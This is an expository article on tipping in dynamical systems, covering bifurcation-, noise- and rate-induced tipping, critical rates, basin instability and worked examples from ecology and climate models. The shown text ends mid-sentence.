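# Tipping without a bifurcation: how the speed of change or random noise alone can push a system into a different state

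## Stable states, moving conditions and three ways to tip

A tipping point is the moment when a system that was changing gradually or not at all shifts abruptly into a different state. Ecologists use the term for lakes that turn from clear to murky, climate scientists for ocean currents and ice sheets, and engineers for power grids that black out. The usual explanation is that some outside condition has crossed a threshold beyond which the old state no longer exists or is no longer stable. Mathematicians call such a threshold a bifurcation.

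A system can also shift abruptly without crossing such a threshold. In rate-induced tipping, an outside condition changes too fast for the system to keep up, and the system ends up in a different state, although a slower change of the same size would not have tipped it. In noise-induced tipping, random disturbances push the system out of a state that is still stable. Noise-induced tipping has a large literature, much of it from physics, while rate-induced tipping became a distinct subject only in the early 2010s.

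### A ball in a landscape

The state x of a system is the number, or set of numbers, that describes its condition at a given moment: the temperature of an ocean, say, or the density of algae in a lake. The forcing, λ(t), is an outside condition that changes with time and acts on the system, such as sunlight or the inflow of nutrients. The two meet in one equation,

dx/dt = f(x, λ(t)),

which means that the speed and direction of the state's change depend on where the state is now and on the value of the forcing at that moment. Hold the forcing at one value and what remains is the frozen system. Nobody has to freeze an actual lake for this. The frozen system is a way of asking where the lake would end up if today's conditions lasted for ever.

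The standard picture is a ball in a hilly landscape. The ball's position represents the system's state, and the ball moves downhill at a speed equal to the slope under it. It has no momentum, so it stops at the bottom. A valley floor is a stable state, because a ball nudged a little way up the side rolls back. A hilltop is an unstable state, because a ball balanced there rolls away at the slightest push. The valley where the ball starts is the base state. A valley's basin of attraction is the set of all places from which the ball rolls into it, and the hilltop between two valleys marks the boundary between their basins. The relaxation time is how long the ball takes to return after a small nudge, which is short in a steep valley and long in a flat one.

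Numbers help, and one small equation is enough for most of what follows. It comes from *Tipping points in open systems* (2018), by Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, the corrected text of a paper that first appeared in 2012:

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ.

When λ = 0 and μ = 1, the state does not change at x = −1 or x = 1. Near −1 the state moves back towards −1, so −1 is the base state. Near 1 it moves away from 1, so 1 is the hilltop. The basin of attraction of the base state is every x below 1. From any point above 1, x grows without limit, which is this model's crude version of "a different state". A small disturbance around the base state shrinks by a factor of e, to about 37% of its size, in a time of 1/(2√μ), which is half a time unit here.

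Changing λ shifts the whole landscape sideways without altering its shape. The valley is at −λ − √μ and the hilltop at −λ + √μ, so the distance between them does not depend on λ. Changing μ does alter the shape.

Feudel (2023), in *Rate-induced tipping in ecosystems and climate*, describes the limits of the landscape picture. The picture is exact when a single number describes the state. With several numbers, it works only for gradient systems, in which the state always moves straight down a slope, and most nonlinear systems are not gradient systems. In an example from Ashwin and colleagues, the state moves in a plane and spirals into its base state. The basin of attraction is a disc, and a state that starts exactly on its rim circles there forever. A ball that only rolls downhill could not do this, because it would have to return to its starting height. Mathematicians can still compute a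 substitute landscape for such systems, called a quasipotential, but the ball no longer simply rolls down it.

In higher dimensions the hilltop also becomes more like a mountain pass. Feudel describes the boundary between two basins as the set of states that move towards an unstable saddle state, which attracts along some directions and repels along others. The terms "base state", "basin of attraction" and "relaxation time" still apply, because they refer only to where the frozen system settles and how quickly.

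### The fold, and the slowness it takes for granted

Suppose μ is the forcing and falls slowly from 1. At μ = 0.25 the valley has moved to −0.5 and the hilltop to 0.5. At μ = 0.01 they are at −0.1 and 0.1, and at μ = 0 they merge. For any μ below zero there is no valley and the state increases wherever it starts, so the ball rolls away. This is a fold bifurcation (also called a saddle-node bifurcation), in which a stable and an unstable state of the frozen system meet and disappear. Raising μ again afterwards does not bring the ball back, because by then it is on the far side of the hilltop that reappears.

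Most people who speak of a tipping point mean bifurcation-induced tipping through a fold. Feudel's examples include shallow European lakes, where farm nutrients tip clear water with plants on the bottom into a turbid, algae-filled state. Not all bifurcations cause trouble. In a review that Ashwin and colleagues draw on, Thompson and Sieber call a bifurcation safe if a nearby stable state takes over, explosive if the system starts to range more widely but keeps returning to the neighbourhood of its old state, and dangerous if the new state is unrelated to the old one. The fold is dangerous in this sense. It also has a critical level of forcing, which is the property that makes thresholds so attractive to policymakers. Wieczorek, Xie and Ashwin (2021) stress in *Rate-Induced Tipping* that a system that passes this level tips however slowly it does so.

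This account assumes that the system stays close to its base state all the way to the fold, so the forcing must change much more slowly than the system recovers. Ashwin and colleagues quote a condition from Thompson and Sieber, which requires the drift rate of the parameters to be far smaller than the system's slowest recovery rate, and that rate to be far smaller than the system's other recovery rates. They object that the drift rate is hard to define in a way that does not depend on the choice of coordinates, and that a given system is not guaranteed to satisfy the condition.

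In the small equation, the relaxation time is 0.5 at μ = 1 but 5 at μ = 0.01, and it grows without limit as μ approaches zero. The assumption therefore breaks down close enough to the fold, however slow the forcing. One known consequence is that the system tips some way past the critical level. *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems* (Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues, 2023) notes another: a system can exceed a critical level for a while and return without tipping, provided the excursion is short compared with the system's own timescale.

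These are corrections to the threshold account, but forcing that changes about as fast as the system recovers can tip it without crossing a threshold. Ritchie and colleagues argue that this deserves more concern than it gets, because human activity is now quickly changing the conditions of the climate, ecosystems and infrastructure. Their argument is a reason to look for rate-induced tipping, but it is not evidence that conditions could change fast enough to tip any particular lake or current.

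### From weather to a classification

The two mechanisms that need no bifurcation have separate histories. Ashwin and colleagues trace the one for noise to *Stochastic climate models* (Hasselmann, 1976). Hasselmann split the climate system into a fast part, the weather, which responds within days, and a slow part, including the oceans, ice sheets and vegetation, which takes months, years or longer. He treated the weather as a stream of random pushes that add up in the slow part, as knocks from light molecules add up in the motion of a heavy particle in a fluid. If nothing pulls it back, the slow part wanders, and its typical distance from the start grows with the square root of time.

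Hasselmann faulted the feedback models of his day for predicting "flip-flop transitions" between climate states when the records showed variation at every timescale, and he was not trying to explain sudden jumps himself. But if the slow part has two valleys instead of none, the same random pushes will eventually carry it over the hill between them. Sutera calculated this for a simple energy-balance model of the Earth and found a characteristic time of about 100,000 years between jumps from warm to cold or back. That matched the observed average well but left open why the real transitions look periodic.

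Research on rate-induced tipping started later. The earliest study listed by Ritchie and colleagues is Stocker and Schmittner's 1997 paper on how the Atlantic's overturning circulation depends on the rate at which carbon dioxide rises. Two papers followed in 2011, one by Luke and Cox and one by Wieczorek and others, on the "compost bomb", in which peat soils can heat up abruptly when the air above them warms too quickly. Neither noise nor a bifurcation could explain that instability.

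Ashwin, Wieczorek, Vitolo and Cox, all then at the University of Exeter, had begun discussing the general problem in autumn 2010, during a programme on climate mathematics at the Isaac Newton Institute. Their 2012 paper divided tipping in open systems (systems with an outside input) into three categories:

- Bifurcation-induced tipping (B-tipping): the system changes abruptly because its base state goes through a bifurcation.
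- Noise-induced tipping (N-tipping): random fluctuations make the system leave the neighbourhood of its base state.
- Rate-induced tipping (R-tipping): the base state moves continuously as the forcing changes, and the system fails to track it.

Tracking means staying close to the moving base state, which Ashwin and colleagues call a "quasi-static attractor" and Wieczorek and colleagues call a "moving sink". The term "noise-induced transition" is more likely to mislead. Feudel points out that many studies use it for a qualitative change in the probability distribution of the state as the noise gets stronger, rather than for one system escaping from one valley.

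Ashwin and colleagues showed that each mechanism can cause tipping on its own, and they produced all three in a single simple climate model by changing its settings. They also wrote that any open system may combine the mechanisms, and they sketched three ways that speed and bifurcation might interact. In the first, a slow ramp (a change of the forcing from one fixed level to another) tips the system at a bifurcation, but a fast enough ramp gets through the dangerous stretch without tipping it. In the second, slow ramps are safe and fast ones tip the system. In the third, both slow and fast ramps tip the system, but a band of speeds in between is safe. Slowing a ramp that crosses a bifurcation therefore does not always make it safer, and someone who knows that a system tipped but not how fast the forcing changed cannot tell which mechanism was responsible.

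Noise further complicates the diagnosis. Feudel remarks that disturbances in nature always come mixed, and that theorists separate them because the separate cases are easier to analyse. Researchers now study the mixed case too. *Quantifying combined rate- and noise-induced transitions in a multiscale system* (2026) starts from the same three mechanisms and then examines rate and noise acting together.

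Feudel adds shock-induced tipping, in which a single large disturbance, such as an epidemic among a coral reef's sea urchins, pushes the system into a different state, as a long run of small disturbances can in noise-induced tipping. *Frequency-induced Tipping* (2026) argues for another type, in which a periodic forcing resonates with a system's own rhythm until the swings carry it out of its basin of attraction. The base state would remain stable if the forcing were held constant at any of its values, so this is also tipping without a bifurcation. These types are defined by their triggers, but the most important distinction here is whether the base state still existed and was stable when the system left it.

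### What "without any bifurcation" claims

Noise can tip a system even when the landscape does not move. Feudel's example is a change in the bed of the North Sea at the end of the 1990s, when dominance shifted between a brittle star and a burrowing mud shrimp while environmental conditions showed no significant change. Ecologists have proposed fluctuations in the water's movement as the cause, but this hypothesis rests partly on the lack of any other visible trigger, which is a common weakness of noise explanations.

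The small equation shows how speed alone can cause tipping. If μ stays at 1 while λ rises from 0 to 3, the valley moves from −1 to −4 and the hilltop from 1 to −2. If λ were frozen at any value along the way, the valley would be equally deep and the relaxation time would still be 0.5. When λ rises slowly, the ball follows the valley to −4. When λ jumps straight to 3, the ball is still at −1, but the hilltop has moved past it to −2, so the ball rolls away from the valley. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) uses the same image of the whole landscape shifting quickly while the system stays roughly where it was. Between the slow rise and the jump, there is a critical rate above which the system tips instead of tracking the valley.

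If the conditions were frozen at any moment, even during the fast rise, the system would still have its stable state. This example has no critical levels. Wieczorek and colleagues write that the moving stable state is "continuously available", but that the system cannot adjust quickly enough to its changing position.

Bifurcations still have a place in the theory. Suppose that λ rises at a constant speed and an observer travels along with the valley. To this observer the valley stands still, and its motion appears as a steady sideways push on the ball. The push gets stronger as the speed increases, until no resting place is left. In the travelling frame, this is an ordinary fold bifurcation. Ashwin and colleagues anticipate the objection that rate-induced tipping is therefore just bifurcation-induced tipping. They answer that the speed is constant, whereas in bifurcation-induced tipping the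 forcing itself changes over time and passes through the critical value. The bifurcation affects the system's ability to track the base state, while the base state itself stays intact. The reduction to a fold also works only because the speed is constant. When the forcing speeds up and slows down, as it does in any change with a beginning and an end, there is in general no travelling frame in which the problem stands still.

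## How a system falls behind a moving equilibrium

A system that follows a moving base state trails it by some distance. Ashwin and colleagues first work out this distance for the simplest kind of recovery, in which the pull towards the base state is proportional to the distance from it:

dx/dt = M(x − x̃).

Here x̃ is the position of the base state and M is a negative number, so |M| is the recovery rate and 1/|M| the relaxation time. Let the base state move at a constant speed r. Its motion widens the gap at rate r, while recovery narrows the gap at a rate of |M| times its size. The gap stops changing when the two rates are equal, at

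lag = r/|M|.

The lag is therefore the distance the base state covers in one relaxation time. With |M| = 2 and r = 0.5, the lag is 0.25. If the base state starts moving suddenly, the lag reaches 63% of its final size after one relaxation time and 95% after three.

This equation cannot produce tipping on its own, because a higher speed only lengthens the lag. Ashwin and colleagues therefore add a tipping radius R by hand. The system counts as having tipped once its distance from the base state reaches R, and they regard the model as unphysical beyond that point. For steady drift, the critical rate is then R|M|. With R = 1 and |M| = 2, the system tracks the base state at any speed below 2. Tipping starts when the base state travels a distance R in about one relaxation time.

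Whether a system falls behind depends on how fast its base state moves, which can differ greatly from how fast the forcing changes. If one unit of forcing shifts the base state by 100 units, the forcing can tip the system at a hundredth of the speed it would need if the shift were one unit. The speed of the forcing alone is therefore not enough to judge whether the change is slow enough for the system to keep up.

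### When the speed varies

If the drift speed changes over time, the lag depends on past speeds as well as the current one. In the linear model, the lag is a weighted sum of all earlier drift speeds, and the weight falls to 37% of its value with each relaxation time further back. A very short burst of speed adds little to the lag. For example, if the base state moves at ten times the critical rate for a hundredth of a relaxation time, the lag reaches only about a tenth of the tipping radius.

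Ashwin and colleagues (2012) extended the steady criterion to varying speeds by replacing r with the highest speed so far. They gave one condition under which the system was safe and another under which it would tip. Hobbs, Ashwin and colleagues (2013) corrected the argument in *Erratum*, and the later text includes the revision. The safety condition still holds for a state described by a single number, so such a system has not tipped if the speed has never exceeded R|M|. The tipping condition is wrong, and the corrected text does not replace it. The short burst is a counterexample, because its highest speed is far above critical but the system does not tip.

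The safety condition also changes when the state consists of several numbers. Suppose a state in a plane returns to its base state at rate 1 while circling it at rate 5 (in radians per time unit), as in one of the paper's examples. If the base state drifts in a straight line at a steady speed r, the lag is only 0.196r, because the circling keeps turning the gap around. The 2012 criterion would allow any varying drift at speeds up to about 5.1R. But if the base state itself moves in a circle, in the same direction and at the same rate 5, the pushes add up and the lag grows to r, about five times as large. The system then tips at a speed of 3R, even though that speed is safe under the 2012 criterion. The corrected condition uses the rate at which disturbances die away, which is 1 here, so it allows speeds only up to R.

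### Recovery that weakens with distance

The linear model leaves open where R comes from. In the small equation from the previous section, dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ, the hilltop supplies a natural distance. Let the forcing rise steadily, dλ/dt = r, so that valley and hilltop both move left at speed r. With y = x + λ, which measures the position as seen by someone travelling with the landscape, the equation becomes

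dy/dt = y² − μ + r.

In this frame the valley is at −√μ and the hilltop at √μ. The moving system settles at y = −√(μ − r), where the right-hand side is zero, so it trails the valley by √μ − √(μ − r). The right-hand side is also zero at y = √(μ − r), but this point repels the system, and beyond it the system runs away. As r rises, the two points approach each other. They merge at the critical rate, r = μ, and above that rate the system has nowhere to settle.

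For μ = 1 the recovery rate at the bottom of the valley is 2, so the linear formula gives a lag of r/2. The following table compares this estimate with the exact lag and shows how long the trailing system takes to recover from a small disturbance.

| Drift speed r | Exact lag | Linear lag | Recovery time while drifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.051 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.293 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
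| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.495 | 5 |

The linear formula is accurate for slow drift but becomes less accurate as the drift speeds up, and its estimate of the critical rate is worse still. If R is the distance from valley to hilltop, 2√μ, the formula gives a critical rate of 2√μ × 2√μ = 4μ, four times the true value.

The factor of four arises because the linear model overestimates how fast the system returns to the valley. At a distance d from the valley (still with μ = 1), the linear model gives a return speed of 2d, which grows to 4 at the hilltop. The real return speed is 2d − d², which peaks at 1 when d = 1, halfway to the hilltop, and falls to zero at the hilltop itself. The system therefore cannot keep up with a valley that moves faster than 1.

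Ashwin and colleagues correct the linear estimate by using an "effective tipping radius" of √μ/2, which gives the right critical rate. But they derive this radius from the exact answer, and it is only half the system's actual lag at that rate (√μ). They also warn that the effective radius can depend on the shape of the basin, the nonlinearities and the path of the forcing. For a system whose critical rate nobody has computed, the linear formula gives at best an order of magnitude, and in this example it overestimates the rate the system can withstand.

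The critical rate also depends on where the system is when the drift begins. Suppose the drift starts suddenly while the system is at position y₀ relative to the landscape, where zero is halfway between the valley floor and the hilltop. Ashwin and colleagues find that the critical rate is μ if y₀ is at or below zero, but only μ − y₀² if y₀ lies between zero and the hilltop. With μ = 1, a system that starts at the valley floor can follow any drift slower than 1. The limit falls to 0.75 for a system that starts at y₀ = 0.5, and to 0.19 for one that starts at 0.9. All three would settle at the valley floor if the landscape stood still. A recent disturbance can therefore make a system tip under a drift that it would otherwise follow easily, which is one way noise and speed work together.

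Starting further from the hilltop does not raise the critical rate above μ, because the system still has to pass through the region where it moves too slowly to keep up with the equilibrium.

Just above the critical rate, the system takes a long time to pass through that stretch. At r = 1.01, a system that starts at the valley floor takes about 30 time units to run away, or about 60 relaxation times of the frozen system. For most of that time it trails the valley by roughly one unit and almost seems to be tracking it. The valley moves about 30 units before the system runs away. If the forcing stopped after the valley had moved three units, the system would still be on the safe side of the hilltop and would return to the valley floor.

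### Is it only a bifurcation in disguise?

The objection that rate-induced tipping is only a bifurcation rests on the change of frame from x to y. Ashwin and colleagues reply that the fold affects the ability to track, not the base state. This distinction matters in practice. The frozen system has the same relaxation time of 0.5 at r = 0.99 and at r = 1.01, so inspecting it cannot reveal that one drift is safe and the other is not. The remedy also depends on the kind of threshold. Slowing the forcing protects a system that has only a critical rate, but if there is a critical level, the forcing must stay short of it or come back quickly enough.

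For a ramp that starts and ends, the change of frame does not remove time from the problem. Zhang (2023), in *An Application of Optimal Control Theory to R-Tipping*, carries out the same change of coordinates for such a ramp. The result, with μ = 1, is

dy/dt = y² − 1 + dλ/dt,

in which the last term is now a pulse that rises from zero and falls back to zero. The area under the pulse always equals the total height of the ramp. A slower ramp makes the pulse lower and wider.

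A straight ramp rises at a constant slope until it reaches its final height and then stops. To tip the system, the ramp must last long enough to carry it from the valley at y = −1 past the hilltop at y = 1. Zhang gives the equation for the critical slope, which is about 2.16 for a ramp of height 3, exactly 2 for height π, and about 1.08 for height 10. For an endless ramp it falls to 1, the steady-drift value. A system that would tip under an endless drift of 1.5 can therefore avoid tipping if the drift stops soon enough.

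Zhang then proves that any ramp that tips this system, if it rises by the same amount as the critical straight ramp and never turns back, must at some moment be at least as steep. The slope of the critical straight ramp is therefore a safe speed limit, and applying it requires knowing how far the forcing will go but not its exact shape. A ramp may exceed this limit briefly without tipping the system.

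A smooth, S-shaped ramp also has an exact critical rate. Let dλ/dt = ρλ(3 − λ), so that λ climbs from 0 to 3 and moves fastest at 1.5. Ritchie and Sieber (2015), in *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping*, report that the critical value of ρ is 4/3 and that the system then moves along the line x = −λ/3 − 1. On that line x + λ = 2λ/3 − 1, so dx/dt = (x + λ)² − 1 = −(4/9)λ(3 − λ). Staying on the line also requires dx/dt = −(1/3)dλ/dt = −(ρ/3)λ(3 − λ). The two agree only if ρ = 4/3. The line starts at x = −1, the old valley, and ends at x = −2, the new hilltop.

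At its fastest, this critical ramp moves at a speed of 3, while the critical speed is 2.16 for a straight ramp of the same height and 1 for endless drift. For S-shaped ramps, the critical peak speed is h/(h − 2), where h is the height, so it is 1.25 for a height of 10 and approaches 1 as h increases. *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping (2016)* derives the same limit for a wider class of systems, showing that the critical peak speed of a long, gentle ramp approaches the steady-drift value. The critical rate therefore depends on both the system and the forcing. The formula also implies that no speed is enough when the height is 2 or less, which is a case of the condition on basins discussed in the next section.

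Ritchie and Sieber observe that when ρ is only slightly above 4/3, the system does not escape until λ is close to 3 and the forcing has slowed almost to a stop.

Rate-induced tipping in this model can still be described as a bifurcation if λ is treated as a second state variable, which makes the ramp part of the system. The critical ramp then corresponds to a path that joins the old base state to the new hilltop. Mathematicians count the appearance of such a path as a global bifurcation, and Ritchie and Sieber describe the tipping in those terms. Their description is correct, but the bifurcation occurs in the enlarged system that includes the ramp, not in the frozen system, where λ is held fixed.

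Hoyer-Leitzel and Nadeau (2021), in *Rethinking the Definition of Rate-Induced Tipping*, define rate-induced tipping as a bifurcation in which the path that nearby trajectories converge to stops attracting them at some value of the rate parameter. They criticize two definitions based on distance from the base state. The first uses a fixed radius, but a lag can grow without any tipping. In their example, dx/dt = −(x − e^(rt)), the base state grows exponentially and the system falls ever further behind, by re^(rt)/(1 + r), yet every starting point ends up on the same path at any speed. The second, stricter definition requires the lag to eventually vanish, so under steady drift it would count the small equation as tipped at every speed above zero.

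Kuehn and Longo showed that the new definition agrees with the old one for a single state variable and a forcing that settles to constant levels. When Hoyer-Leitzel and Nadeau wrote their paper, it was still an open question whether the two definitions agree for several state variables. They also cite work by Longo and others on a system with an additional varying input, in which tracking and tipping can alternate over several ranges of the rate parameter, so there is no single critical rate.

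### A ramp in the plane

Ashwin and colleagues study both kinds of drift in their spiral example (the subcritical Hopf normal form), whose disc-shaped basin has radius 1. With steady drift, the moving frame again gives the exact critical rate, which is 0.385 without rotation and 3.55 with rotation at rate 5. At the critical rate, the trailing state vanishes in a fold if rotation is slow. If rotation is fast, the state persists but becomes unstable, and the system spirals away.

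For the unsteady case, they shifted the base state smoothly by 8 units, using a ramp with the same S-shape as before. The system tracked the base state at ρ = 4.76 and tipped at ρ = 4.8. They have no formula for the critical value, but estimated it by simulation at 4.78. Jan Sieber suggested to them that it could also be computed numerically, by finding the path from the old base state to the boundary of the new basin.

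The value 4.78 is probably the ramp's peak speed, rather than ρ as defined in the paper's ramp formula. By that formula, ρ = 4.78 gives a peak speed of about 76, and the disc would cover most of its eight units in roughly a ninth of a time unit. At a rotation rate of 5, the state cannot move faster than about 5 inside the disc, so the disc would leave it behind long before ρ reached 4.76. The simulation could instead have used a much faster rotation, but that seems less likely. If 4.78 is the peak speed, the critical peak speed of this ramp is moderately above the 3.55 for endless drift, as in the one-dimensional example.

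### A critical rate in closed form

Most models do not give a formula for the critical rate. *A minimal model for rate-induced tipping to extinction (2026)* follows two populations, which survive at a rate of 0.01 and die out permanently at 0.03. Its critical rate comes from an approximation that holds when two of the model's quantities are small, and the result has to be checked numerically.

Yoshioka (2026), in *Rate-induced tipping in a solvable model with the Allee effect*, constructs a population model that can be solved exactly for any change of its threshold. The Allee effect means that a population below a certain size a shrinks instead of growing. Above a, it grows towards the carrying capacity K, which is the base state. With g for the growth rate, the equation for the population X is

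dX/dt = gX (ln K − ln X)(ln X − ln a).

The logarithms make it solvable. Put W = 1/(ln K − ln X), which is zero when the population is extinct and grows without limit as X approaches K. Then

dW/dt = g(W ln(K/a) − 1),

which is linear in W, even if a changes with time. The solution gives an exact test. A population that starts at X₀ dies out in finite time if

g ∫₀^∞ exp(−g ∫₀^s ln(K/a(u)) du) ds > 1/ln(K/X₀).

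The left side depends only on the threshold's history, and the right side only on the starting population. Yoshioka concludes that extinction depends on the accumulated effect of the threshold, not its value at any one moment. Similarly, the lag in the linear model was a sum of past speeds.

Yoshioka does not print a critical rate, but one follows if the threshold rises in a way that makes the integrals easy. Let it start at a₀ and rise towards K according to ln(K/a) = ln(K/a₀)/(1 + ρt). The left side of the test then equals g/(g ln(K/a₀) − ρ), or is infinite if ρ is at least g ln(K/a₀). For a population that starts between a₀ and K, the condition reduces to

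ρ > g ln(X₀/a₀).

With K = 1, g = 1, a₀ = 0.1 and X₀ = 0.5, the critical rate is ln 5, about 1.61. At ρ = 1.5, the population stays above the rising threshold and approaches K. At exactly the critical rate, it always remains just above the threshold. At ρ = 1.7 it dies out after about 183 time units, and at ρ = 2 after about 22. If the population starts at 0.2 instead of 0.5, the critical rate falls to 0.69.

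The mechanism differs slightly from the moving valley because K stays fixed while the threshold (the hilltop) moves and catches up with a population that has not yet grown enough. A population exactly at K would never tip, however fast the threshold moved. Yoshioka calculates the same effect for a threshold that rises along an S-shaped curve from about 0.1 to 0.9 around t = 1. Every starting population he tabulates from 0.12 to 0.40 dies out, although all begin above the threshold.

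Yoshioka also fits the model to the membership of Japan's inland fisheries cooperatives, which rose from 215,384 in 1963 to 567,113 in 1983 and had fallen to 213,182 by 2023. The fitted curve follows the data closely and reaches zero in 2051. This is weak evidence of rate-induced tipping, because the model has seven adjustable parameters and is fitted to twelve data points. The fitted threshold is also one member below the carrying capacity of 1,590,459. This leaves the base state almost no basin of attraction, so the fit nearly describes a base state that disappears.

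## Which systems can be tipped by speed alone

No ramp of height 2 or less could tip the small equation, dx/dt = (x + λ)² − 1, because its valley and hilltop are 2 apart. If λ rises by less than 2, the old valley floor is still on the safe side of the new hilltop, so the ball rolls back into the valley even if λ jumps instantly.

This check needs only the frozen system at two values of the forcing. It tests whether the old base state lies outside the new one's basin of attraction, a condition that O'Keeffe and Wieczorek (2019) named basin instability in *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems*. The check doesn't determine how fast the forcing must change to cause tipping.

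When the condition holds, the system tracks its base state under slow forcing but ends up in a different basin of attraction after a sudden jump in the forcing, so at least one critical rate must lie in between.

The direction of the change matters too. If λ falls from 0 to −3, the valley moves to 2 and the hilltop to 4, and a ball left at −1 rolls to the new valley. Fast increases in λ can therefore tip the small equation, but decreases of any size or speed cannot.

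### What is proved and what is only observed

If a system has basin instability, some forcing exists that tips it by its speed. Ritchie and colleagues credit the proof to Kiers and Jones and to Wieczorek and colleagues. Wieczorek and colleagues prove the result for any number of state variables, provided that the base state is an equilibrium, the threshold has a simple form, and the forcing settles to constant levels at both ends. They use the wider term "threshold instability" because the boundary that the system crosses need not separate two stable states.

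This result shows only that some forcing tips the system. Speeding up a given ramp by a common factor may not be enough, and the ramp may need different timing along the same path. Ashwin, Perryman and Wieczorek (2016) construct such a ramp in *Parameter shifts for nonautonomous systems in low dimension*, for a system whose state is a single number. The ramp moves quickly through the stretch between the old position and the dangerous basin, and slowly everywhere else.

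They also give an example that shows why the timing matters. As λ goes from −1 to 1, the base state climbs from 0.2 to 2 and returns to 0.2. From λ = −0.3 onwards there is a second stable state below it, with a hilltop between the two. The hilltop is at about 0.6 when λ = 0 and at −0.36 when λ = 1. The starting position of 0.2 is therefore on the lower state's side of the hilltop in the middle of the ramp, but on the base state's side at the end.

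If the ramp is slow, the system follows its base state up and down again. At an intermediate speed, the system is still low when the hilltop appears above it, and it ends up in the second state. A very fast ramp ends before the system has moved much, and the system returns to the base state. This one-way ramp therefore tips the system only at speeds between two critical rates, a risk that comparing the start with the end would not reveal.

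Whether basin instability is also necessary depends on the number of state variables. For systems with one, Ashwin and colleagues prove that it is necessary in the sense that no speed causes an irreversible shift if every earlier position of the base state lies in the basin of every later one. The proof relies on the fact that a single variable can only move straight towards its base state, without first swinging away.

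In a plane it can, and the guarantee fails. The spiral system from the previous section is an example. Its basin is a disc of radius 1, it rotates at rate 5, and the pull towards the centre at distance d is d − d³. If the base state moves round a circle of radius 0.1, also at rate 5, no two of its positions are more than 0.2 apart, so a jump from any one to any other leaves the system well inside the basin.

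But the pushes add up, as they did in the linear example with rotation. The gap grows at a rate of 0.5 − d + d³, which stays positive because the pull never exceeds 0.385. After about four laps the gap reaches 1 and the system escapes, even if the base state stops after the fifth lap exactly where it began. At a quarter of the speed, or at four times the speed, the gap would stay below 0.3 for all five laps.

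Wieczorek and colleagues cite published two-dimensional examples of the same failure. Ritchie and colleagues, however, report that the condition appears to be both necessary and sufficient in many examples, including all of their own. Those examples are a handful of small models with smooth one-way ramps or single pulses. A system with several variables can be tipped by speed if it fails the check, and may still be at risk if it passes, particularly if it has a natural rhythm that the forcing could match.

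### The solution that started long ago

The critical rate depends on the system's state when the forcing begins to change. To define a critical rate that depends only on the system and the forcing, theorists set the starting point in the distant past.

A pullback attractor is the path of a system that had been sitting undisturbed in its base state for a very long time before conditions began to change. To find its position at a given moment in the ramp, one runs the system up to that moment from a start near the old base state, then repeats the run from earlier and earlier start times. Differences between runs shrink at the system's recovery rate, so two runs that begin 0.5 apart differ by only about 0.00002 after ten relaxation times. The runs therefore converge on a single position, and the positions for all moments together form the path. Ashwin and colleagues prove that each stable state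 of the old conditions has exactly one such path.

In rate-induced tipping, the system's path ends at the new position of its base state if the forcing is slow, but ends elsewhere at some higher rate.

At exactly the critical rate, the system typically ends on the basin boundary, just as the critical path for the S-shaped ramp ended on the new hilltop. In systems with more variables, an edge state replaces the hilltop. This is the unstable state on the boundary that other states on the boundary move towards. It can be a single point, as in the ecosystem model below, or a repelling cycle, as in the ocean-circulation model of Ritchie and colleagues.

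To find critical rates, Wieczorek and colleagues replace time with a variable that runs from −1 to 1, so that the infinite past and the infinite future become ordinary places in an enlarged system. At a critical rate, a path connects the old base state to the edge state, as in Ritchie and Sieber's description of the small equation. Existing software can detect this connection and follow it as other parameters change, which is much easier than searching the outcomes of thousands of simulations.

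Near the critical rate, the system stays close to the edge state for a while before it recovers or tips. In the small equation, a deviation from the edge state grows like e^(2t), so bringing the rate ten times closer to critical lengthens this delay by only about 1.15 time units. During the delay, a run that will recover looks nearly the same as one that will tip.

### Systems that move in steps

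Some systems do not flow. Insects that breed once a year, or any process that updates at fixed intervals, move in steps, and this changes which forcing is dangerous. A stepped version of the small equation is

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + η[(xₙ + λ)² − 1],

where η is the step size. For η below 1 the valley and the hilltop are where they were, and the valley is still stable. For a steady rise in λ the critical speed is also unchanged, at η per step, or 1 per unit of time.

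With λ = 0, the flowing system's basin contains everything below 1, while the stepped system's basin also has a lower edge, at −1 − 1/η. A state below that edge is so far from the valley, and pulled toward it so strongly, that one step carries it past both the valley and the hilltop.

With η = 0.5, the lower edge is 3 units below the midpoint between valley and hilltop. If λ drops suddenly from 0 to −3, the change that was harmless above, the system at −1 is then 4 units below the midpoint, past the edge. Its next step is 0.5 × (16 − 1) = 7.5, which takes it to 3.5 units above the midpoint. The hilltop is only 1 unit above the midpoint, so the system runs away. With η = 0.1, the edge is 11 units below the midpoint, and a drop of 3 is safe again.

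The proof of the one-variable guarantee also doesn't apply here, because it needs a state that approaches the base state from one side, and a state that moves in steps can land on alternate sides. Comparing an old position with a new basin still works, but the basin has to be that of the stepped system. A smooth equation used to approximate a process with large steps can miss a boundary that only the steps create.

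### The tilted fold

The textbook fold cannot tip by speed alone. As its forcing approaches the critical level, the valley and the hilltop move towards each other symmetrically, and the old valley floor always stays on the safe side. Ritchie and colleagues therefore tilt it:

dx/dt = −x[(x − A − sλ)² + λ].

For negative λ, the base state is at A + sλ + √(−λ) and the hilltop is at A + sλ − √(−λ). They merge in a fold at λ = 0. The state x = 0 is also stable and represents collapse. The tilt s makes both branches slide up or down as λ changes. The textbook form is accurate only close to the fold. Further away, the branches of real systems are expected to deviate from it, and the tilt is a simple version of such a deviation.

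Basin instability sets in when the hilltop reaches the old position of the base state. Setting the two expressions equal gives a simple condition,

√(−λ_old) − √(−λ_new) = 1/s.

The main example has A = 3.2, s = 4 and a starting level of λ = −0.5. Basin instability begins after a rise of 0.291, at λ = −0.209, while reaching the fold takes a rise of 0.5. If s were below 1.41, the forcing would reach the fold before basin instability began, and speed alone could not tip the system.

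In one example, λ rises by 0.4 to −0.1, which moves the base state from 1.91 to 3.12 and the hilltop from 0.49 to 2.48. A system still at 1.91 after this change would be well below the new hilltop. The system follows the base state when the rate parameter ρ is 1, but collapses to zero when ρ is 3.

Ritchie and colleagues plot the outcomes against the peak change of the forcing and ρ. For a ramp that rises and stays, one curve separates tracking from tipping. At very low rates the curve approaches the fold, at a peak change of 0.5, and at very high rates it approaches 0.291. Each peak change in between has a single critical rate, which falls as the peak change grows. A peak change below 0.291 does not cause tipping at any rate.

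The diagram looks quite different if the forcing rises to a peak and then returns to its starting level. The boundary bends into an S, and a small overshoot of the fold can have three critical rates:

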